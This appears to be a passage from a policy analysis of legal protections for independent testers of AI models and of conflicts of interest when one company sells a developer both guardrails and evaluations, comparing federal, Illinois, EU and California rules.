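People who test a proprietary model without an invitation may lose their accounts or be sued for breaking the terms of service. A safe harbor would protect those who test in good faith, for example by staying away from other users' data and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Researchers have asked developers to promise not to sue these testers or close their accounts. The promise to keep accounts open is at least as important, because testers need an account to use the model.

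The federal discussion draft would instead protect licensed evaluators, giving them immunity from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This could stop a developer from suing over an unfavorable report, as CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs. But licensed evaluators would already have permission to test, and an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak would not be covered. The immunity also seems to extend to negligence, so people harmed by a model might have no claim against the evaluator that approved it.

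Illinois protects whistleblowers only if they are a developer's own employees who deal with serious safety incidents. An outside tester under a nondisclosure agreement doesn't clearly qualify. Members of the public will be able to report incidents to the state, but the law's definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. A researcher who shows that a model will help with a weapon, before anyone has used it that way, probably couldn't report that as an incident.

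### Companies that sell both tests and protection

Suppose a company sells a developer a guardrail for $5 million a year and tests the developer's models for another $200,000. Even if no payment depends on the test results, the company has a strong reason to keep the developer happy, because the guardrail contract is worth 25 times as much as the testing.

| Rule | Force | Effect on this company |
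|---|---|---|
| International network's guidance | Advice | None |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Rules it out, since the guardrail contract is significant other business |
| EU code of practice | Applies to developers that sign | Depends on how the AI Office defines independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | May stop it from auditing the developer, but not from testing the models |
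| California SB 813 | Voluntary, with criteria due by 2028 | Must manage the conflict or risk losing state approval |

The Illinois entry depends on the meaning of "financial interest", which the law doesn't define. Shares in the developer would surely count, so Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI should prevent Scale from serving as Meta's auditor. It is less clear whether a $5 million guardrail contract would count. A court could treat it as a financial interest because the company would lose money if the developer left. It could also decide that the phrase covers only ownership or debt, since the law expressly allows an auditor to accept payment for its services.

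Even a broad reading would leave a large gap, because the ban on financial interests doesn't apply to the work that testing companies sell. The law separately requires a developer's safety plan to describe how it uses outside parties for this work, which is assessing catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The guardrail company could test its own guardrail, and the developer could report that an outside party had assessed its safeguards. The auditor might criticize this arrangement, but the law doesn't require it to.

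Public leaderboards are less regulated. Scale AI can rank Meta's models, and Gray Swan can rank its customers' models, without acting as an auditor. General laws against deceptive business practices still apply, as they did to Network Associates, but they don't require an evaluator to show which of the companies it ranks are its customers.

Developers will already have to publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Illinois could close part of the gap by also requiring them to name each evaluator and disclose what else they buy from it. Under that rule, the guardrail company could keep both contracts, but readers would know about the $5 million.
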